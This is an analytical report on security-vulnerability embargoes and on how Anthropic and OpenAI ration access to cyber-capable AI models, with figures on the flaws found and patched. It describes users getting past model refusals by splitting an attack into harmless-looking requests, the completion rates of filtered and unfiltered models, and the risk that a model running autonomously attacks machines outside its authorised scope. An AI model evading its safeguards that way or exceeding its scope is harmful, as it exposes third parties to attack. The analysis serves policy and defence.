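The secret came out through the repair work. Linux developers work in public, and in December outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of other programs. An AMD engineer's message about why his company's chips did not need the change was another clue. The Register published the story on 2 January, and the companies released the details the next day, six days early. Even after seven months, some of the fixes were not ready. Later in January,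 Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

### PHP in October 2026

The PHP embargo lasted 71 days, a third as long, and AI models contributed to both the discovery and the leak. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif found the more serious of the two flaws through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. If a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was preparing data, PHP could leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker corrupt memory. OpenAI reported the same cause to the PHP Foundation on the same day as Calif, and Wiz reported it 13 days later.

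By October, close to 100 software suppliers were working under the embargo. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw that night by giving a frontier model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day. Moussouris writes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

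The rumours that spread on 20 October gave the flaws' official identification numbers and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. Chainguard's release came at 07:41 UTC the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc said that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had only reported people probing for a way in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report from Amazon that partly supports both men. Amazon recorded several different exploits aimed at its decoy servers from about 02:00 that morning, but couldn't tell whether any would have worked on a real system. Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong to go early, because someone is always probing and an embargo would be worthless if the first probe ended it.

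The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Confirmed break-ins came later and were few:

- Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers running their own code on his decoy servers, in evidence dated 24 October.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave government agencies until 29 October to act, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported.
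- The security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers. The attackers combined the PHP exploit with a second one against the operating system.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that defenders largely averted mass hacking. That may give the embargo and the rush to patch too much credit. Tsai passes on another explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, that the attack depends on successive requests reaching the same slot on the server, which is easy to arrange on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any target, although partners had privately shown it some that worked against several. If the exploit was that unreliable, the websites might have avoided mass hacking even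 with a less careful disclosure.

### How many to tell, and for how long

Moussouris argues that every additional party raises the odds of a leak. So does a longer wait. If each informed company has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any given week, and 100 companies have to keep a secret for ten weeks, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Halving either the number of companies or the number of weeks lowers it to 39%. If the same 100 companies have to keep the secret for only a day, the chance is about 1.4%. Microsoft's short notice periods therefore make a leak less likely, and they also give anyone who steals the information little time to use it before the patch arrives.

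The risk of a leak isn't really constant, though. The Meltdown and PHP embargoes both held for months or weeks, then failed within days of the planned release, when the repair became visible or more people had to handle it. Cutting a month from the middle of either might have done little to prevent the leak. Shortening the last stage by bringing distributors in later could have helped, but it would have given them less time to prepare their versions of the patch.

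Keeping the group small also disadvantages everyone outside it. Joyent's customers were as exposed to Meltdown as Amazon's, but they had to wait while Joyent started from nothing. Excluding CERT/CC removed one possible source of leaks but left the public with poor advice on the first day. The choice of members also did not closely follow public need. The companies running the processor embargo admitted those that could write a fix or that bought large numbers of chips, so Alibaba knew before the US government did.

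### A leaked flaw and a leaked model

These precedents are less useful for deciding who should have access to an AI model, because a leaked flaw becomes less useful to attackers once users have patched it. Installing the patch was enough to protect a Windows machine from the code that leaked in 2012. Fixing a flaw isn't always that quick or complete, but in each case the defenders had a specific job to finish. PHP needed a second patch a month after its incomplete October one. In the SharePoint attacks, intruders stole cryptographic keys that could let them back in after the patch, so operators also had to replace the keys.

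No single patch can undo the leak of a model. Suppose a model has found 50 flaws in a company's products. If an attacker learns of one, the company can patch that one first. If the attacker gets the model itself, he can find the other 49 and then search other companies' software. The model becomes less useful to him only as defenders fix most of what it can find. Even closing the accounts of unauthorised users, such as those who reached Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, would not take away any exploits they had already made.

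Widespread access to capable models also makes flaws harder to keep secret. Chainguard, a security company with its own tools, used a hint to find, in one night, a flaw that the PHP team had spent two months fixing in secret. An ordinary criminal might have taken longer or failed. As open-weight models improve, more people will be able to do the same, and the organisers of an embargo will have to guard against hints about which program to examine, as well as leaks of the flaw itself.

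## Project Glasswing: early access for a selected group

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and would give it to organisations that build or maintain widely used software. The model could find thousands of software flaws, so Anthropic had to decide whom to trust with it, as the organisers of an embargo do with a single flaw. It named the programme Project Glasswing, after a transparent-winged butterfly that, like software flaws, can go unnoticed in plain sight.

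### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at attacking software came with its skill at writing code. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another flaw, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

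Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block attacks. It planned to test new ones on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, and to release models of Mythos Preview's class once the safeguards worked. Anthropic therefore intended the restriction to be temporary from the start, but set no end date.

### Members and terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The rest were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. On launch day, outsiders accessed the model without permission.

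Partners were to use the model for defence. They could scan their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The company also donated $4 million to open-source organisations to support the maintainers who would have to deal with the model's findings. The Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

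### What partners found in their own code

The more than ten thousand serious flaws (those of high or critical severity) that Anthropic reported on 22 May were in the partners' own software. Within a month, most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

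Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed. It withheld the details to protect people still running unpatched software, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with only indirect signs of how many were fixed. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and Microsoft said its monthly patch numbers would keep rising for some time.

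*Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the partners' total at 129,000 verified flaws, but cautions that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed. The May total covered only serious flaws and the October total may not, so comparing them can't show how fast the partners were finding flaws.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

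Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published much more about what happened to those findings. By 22 May the numbers stood as follows:

1. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious.
2. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the 6,202.
3. Of those, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious.
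4. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers. Another 827 were confirmed and waiting.
5. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 and published advisories for 65.

If the unchecked findings are like the checked ones, the 6,202 contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. The 530 include some findings outside the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for findings before anyone checked them. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unchecked reports and relied on the model's own rating to count 175 of them as serious.

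Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window, so more patches would come. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those patches, so it was probably missing some. Open-source maintainers also already had more work than they could do, and Mythos Preview was adding to it.

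Only the first of these implies that the problem would mostly solve itself, and enough time has now passed to test it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all severities the day after the May update. Anthropic's latest count is from 2 November and includes findings from its other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
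|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| **Reported, with no known patch** | **1,499** | **4,458** |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, so waiting did help. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have no known patch more than five months later, long after the 90 days had passed. Some of these flaws were fixed without an announcement, and other reports turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. The rest are evidence of the third reason, a shortage of people to do the work.

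Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled. Maintainers have fixed about three a day since May. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the list even if Anthropic sent no more reports. They will never fix some of these flaws, because many are minor and some affect code that attackers can't normally reach. The two-week average Anthropic gave in May for patching a serious flaw is not very reassuring, because it can only include flaws that had been patched.

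### The load on maintainers

Companies that scan their own code fix flaws much faster. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that looks for flaws in a customer's code and suggests fixes. Customers used it with the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure. Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest that staffing matters more than whether the code is public, since Firefox's code is public but Mozilla pays people to maintain it.

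A volunteer who receives twenty reports on the same day has twenty deadlines to meet and must also rule out worthless AI-written reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they wanted more time to design patches.

But delay has already wasted some effort. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted an earlier case in which Aisle found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

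Anthropic's spending didn't match this problem very well. It offered 25 times as much in model credits as in donations, although the model had made flaws easy to find and the scarce resource was maintainers' time. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund concentrates more on patching, but it too consists of credits. These can help an organisation write and test patches, but they don't pay volunteers to read them.

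By October, human review had fallen far behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Participation is voluntary, and a maintainer who knows the code may well judge a finding faster than an outside firm. But maintainers who opt in take on checking that Anthropic would otherwise pay people to do.

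By 8 October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By 2 November, its count of unchecked reports had fallen to 3,225. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. If both figures cover the same reports, about a third of what maintainers received in bulk was redundant or wrong.

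Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. In November he published his assessment of 34 of them. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. He was still undecided on the other nine.

### Disputed figures

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier was an early critic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and found something "fishy" in the numbers. He objected mainly that Anthropic asked to be trusted but would not release the details.

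Anthropic had begun publishing a ledger in May. Each entry contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of a finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic recorded the finding when it says it did and hasn't altered the text since. Until the description is published, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic then didn't update the ledger until about the start of September, so Schneier's complaint was largely fair when he made it. Anthropic has since named dozens of affected programs and described their flaws. The ledger covers only open-source software, and outsiders still can't check the much larger totals from partners.

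Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers replied that he couldn't know this without the missing data. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise, including Mozilla's results with two successive models and the AI Security Institute's network tests. His case is stronger if he means only that other models could find many of the same flaws. Anthropic itself wrote in May that public models could already find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at exploiting them.

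Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has tracked the project's numbers closely. In September he compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The outside firms' checks in May had also suggested that Claude's severity ratings were too high. A count of "serious" flaws based on the model's own ratings is therefore probably too high by a third or more.

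He also doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, which rose from 90.8% at launch to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Much of this comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms that the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Stenberg applied a narrower test, whether a bug in his program was a security problem. Only six of the 25 reports he had decided passed, although one project is a small sample. Anthropic calls its own rate one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

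Garrity's criticism of the patch rate goes too far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, and calls it a "staggering failure". The 37,966 findings include every crash or suspicion that Claude raised before anyone looked at it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. The 217 fixes come from the ledger, but Anthropic's dashboard for the same day lists 629 patches. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the figures were 202 and 421, and Anthropic has not clearly explained it. His own count of 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, also suggests that 217 is too low, although a CVE entry doesn't prove that a patch exists. The fairest rate is probably the 12% of reported flaws that have a known patch,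 which is still poor.

Attackers have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the programme.

Anthropic has partly accepted its critics' view. On 8 October, it announced a wider programme of help for infrastructure and open-source software and acknowledged that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

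### Wider access from June onwards

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those admitted.

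Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers, whose fixes also protect their customers. This rule favours large suppliers over the organisations that use their products. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this capable, so admitting them 150 at a time would not be enough.

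A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards that block security work useful to attackers. OpenAI was also choosing which defenders could use its strongest tools, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in the industry. The US government then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and later allowed them back.

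In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Customers of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products on the same terms. This reduces the risk of misuse, though less so for open-source code, because an attacker could submit it as their own and would find the list of flaws useful even without an exploit.

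For people who need to direct a model themselves, Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. At first it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with one level of access. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added the Mythos line and divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules:

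| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating intrusions, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
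| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes their security work and accepts the terms. Red Team Access requires evidence of competence and much tighter security, including background checks on staff. An established testing firm can qualify if it was recently credited with discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify for that tier, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators.

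Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of users' prompts to look for abuse. Security firms need separate approval to use the models for clients, who get the finished work but can't prompt the models. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Microsoft's 2025 restriction on early warnings addressed a similar danger.

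Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models. For newcomers, the programme has in effect become the top tier of a larger scheme.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the newest model in the line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. Vetted security teams can use Mythos 5.2 through any of the three tiers, and life scientists have a separate programme. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

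Independent researchers can therefore now get a more capable model than the one Anthropic restricted to about 50 organisations in April. They pay for a subscription plus usage, and often get access within days. They had to wait about six months for this option. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview roughly a month before they could apply.

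## Trusted Access for Cyber: tiered access for verified users

OpenAI had opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to individual researchers much earlier, in February 2026. It began as a trial with GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's best model for security work. OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to have them first. Unlike Glasswing, whose members Anthropic picked, the programme lets anyone apply, and OpenAI relaxes more restrictions for people who prove more about themselves.

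### How a user joins

Applicants submit a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processes (Willison, 2026, *14th April 2026*). Verified users get fewer refusals when they ask about security. In the February trial, researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure.

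Verified users still have to follow OpenAI's usage terms. They may not steal data, create or spread malicious software, or run destructive or unauthorised tests, and automated monitors check for signs of these activities.

A verified account is worth stealing, so OpenAI has tightened its login rules twice. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on a login method that resists phishing (the use of fake pages to collect passwords). Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. From 1 September, every individual in the programme needed a hardware security key, a small physical device, to log in.

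Monitoring also requires OpenAI to see what people are doing. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts, and others reach its models through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that both groups may face limits on permissive models, because OpenAI knows less about who is using the models and why. Such limits are awkward for security firms that have promised their clients confidentiality.

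### Three levels of access in May 2026

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse a finished program without its source code. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it at first. Willison found the announcement difficult to follow. The levels were clearer by 7 May, when OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set them out:

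| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, assessing flaws, analysing malicious software, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on the user | Authorised test attacks and confirming that a flaw is exploitable |

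OpenAI recommended trusted access to GPT-5.5 for most security teams, and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

The company illustrated the access levels with a flaw, disclosed in December 2025, in React, a popular tool for building websites. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit to test a repair. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions of React. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

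The user then asks for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds an attack tool and uses it to take control of a test server.

Trusted access covered making an exploit, but using one on a live system required GPT-5.5-Cyber. The user's request gives the website's address without any evidence that the owner has agreed to the test. The model's answer depends on which account sent the request.

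### Rationing permission

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at security work, and did not expect it to score higher on every test. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), recent tests suggested that ordinary GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, and someone familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber considered it roughly equal to Mythos Preview.

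OpenAI sold the public a model nearly as capable as the one Anthropic withheld, but without permission to use it for certain tasks.

An attacker can't misuse Mythos Preview without first gaining access to it, but he can open an ordinary GPT-5.5 account and try to get around the refusals, perhaps by splitting an attack into requests that look harmless. If he succeeds, he has most of what OpenAI's vetted users have. Vetting those users doesn't stop him, so the safety of tiered access depends largely on the public model's safeguards.

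In April, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of them to be enough for stronger ones. Anthropic thought no company's safeguards were yet good enough for broad release of a model like Mythos Preview. This disagreement explains much of the difference between the two programmes, though either company could have been right about its own model.

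Restricting what the model will do for unverified users is easier on defenders than denying them the model. A small software company without trusted access can still ask GPT-5.5 to review its code, but it may have trouble getting the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw matters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

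### More capable models for fewer users

In June, OpenAI gave approved users an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that it described as more capable as well as more permissive, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) continued the change in August by introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers named after Daybreak, the company's set of security products. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds the specialised Cyber models for people who write exploits or stage test attacks.

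The tiers work on two different kinds of refusal. OpenAI runs filters outside the model that screen security requests, and it also trains the model itself to decline some of them. In August, Blue removed the filters but left the trained refusals in place. OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue.
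- GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

For this kind of work, removing the filters made almost no difference. OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to cover, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for reviewing code or investigating break-ins. It explains why security researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber, which still failed to complete more than two in five requests.

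One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that reads the Chrome browser's cookies without triggering the macOS permission prompt. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so the program would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. In May, OpenAI had listed stealing credentials among the activities its safeguards would still block for verified defenders, but a tester who runs the program on her own machine isn't stealing anything.

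GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit-writing test, Sol with Daybreak Blue did best under the standard step limit.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, was a clearer advance. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Astra was the first model to reach the level of cyber ability that OpenAI calls Critical. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced security features. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks. OpenAI's researchers used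 it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to make working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would need ordinary access to a Linux machine to use one of these exploits, but could then take complete control of the machine.

OpenAI gave the model to a small number of approved Red customers first and planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. At the end of November, organisations still needed separate approval for it. OpenAI also verifies their security arrangements and accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. Customers with zero data retention have to set up an additional form of safety processing. The rules for the main models were then as follows:

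| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
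| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable the reduced safeguards for particular employees or projects. In newer versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to turn them on as well. Members can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security companies that want to do so need to join a separate partner programme.

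These rules are tighter than the ones OpenAI announced in August, which let approved individuals get Blue or Red. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few had access by exception. Shao reports that OpenAI was extending early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's defensive uses to more individual researchers, but the general rules gave researchers working alone only the standard version. They could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, at least for defensive work. Seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic was therefore offering individuals more of its best model than OpenAI was, even though OpenAI was known for broader access.

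### The researchers who lost access in August

In August, five security researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access to the programme. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one researcher "this was an issue on our end."

An error seems more likely than a deliberate purge, although that explanation rests on OpenAI's word. Five people are very few in a programme meant for thousands, and OpenAI was expanding Daybreak that same month, which would have been an odd time to start removing researchers. The researchers still had some reason to suspect a purge. OpenAI was tightening its internal security at the time, isolating risky computing jobs and removing standing privileges, and had just delayed Astra because of its hacking ability.

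A researcher who had passed every check could still lose access to the model without having done anything wrong. A developer's power to close accounts limits misuse, but it can also leave a defender without the model halfway through investigating a break-in. OpenAI's help pages direct people with verification or access problems to customer support, which may be too slow during an investigation. A sensible security team would keep a second model available, possibly an open-weight one that the developer cannot switch off.

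### What a check on the user can prove

The checks provide good evidence of who a user is and whether her employer vouches for her. Suppose an employee of a genuine security firm asks GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack a bank's website. If she has verified herself as an individual, her ID shows who she is. An administrator at her firm had to submit its application, and someone there gave her access, so the firm has in effect vouched for her. If she uses a hardware key, the request probably didn't come from someone who stole her password.

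None of this shows that the bank hired the firm, that the contract covers this website, or that she won't sell what she finds. OpenAI asks members for legal attestations. These give it grounds to act against someone who lied, but they don't prevent lying. Monitoring can catch some abuse but can't confirm that a contract exists. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from registered addresses, but that doesn't limit which machines the model attacks.

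In simple cases, users can prove they have authority over a target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site, and an AI developer could require the same before its model attacks a site. This would stop a tester who had mistyped an address, but not an intruder who already controlled the server, and it wouldn't help with software that anyone can download. In May, OpenAI wrote that responsible expansion required more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had authorisation. Its published checks are strongest on the user's identity.

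Even when an honest user has full permission, a model working on its own for hours may also attack a machine that nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase this risk, and told customers in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It advises members to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems are in scope and review the model's actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the new model to stay within the limits that researchers set. This training matters more as vetted users hand over longer tasks, because identity checks cover only the users.

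### Wide access or a small first group

OpenAI's argument for wide access is partly about fairness. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company promised clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate, so that small organisations would have the same chance as large ones. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced a first group of participants ranging from open-source security teams to large companies.

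OpenAI also argues that the need is urgent. At the end of April, it published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), for what it called democratising AI-powered defence. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, argued that attackers were already using AI and could do real harm with mid-tier models, as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported. That supports the R Street Institute's complaint that restricting the best models hurts defenders without stopping attackers. But it is a better argument for urgency than for loosening those restrictions, because criminals who do harm with a mid-tier model could presumably do more with a better one.

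Anthropic's small first group was easier to supervise, and the company could fill it with suppliers whose fixes also protect their customers. But the group left out the independent researchers who find many of the flaws in other people's software.

Counting organisations exaggerates the difference in risk. If one person in a thousand misuses a permissive model or lets someone steal their account, a programme with 3,000 individual members will have about three bad accounts, and so will 50 companies that each give access to 60 employees. Large companies may screen and supervise their staff better, which would lower the rate, but they also have more valuable secrets for a dishonest employee to sell.

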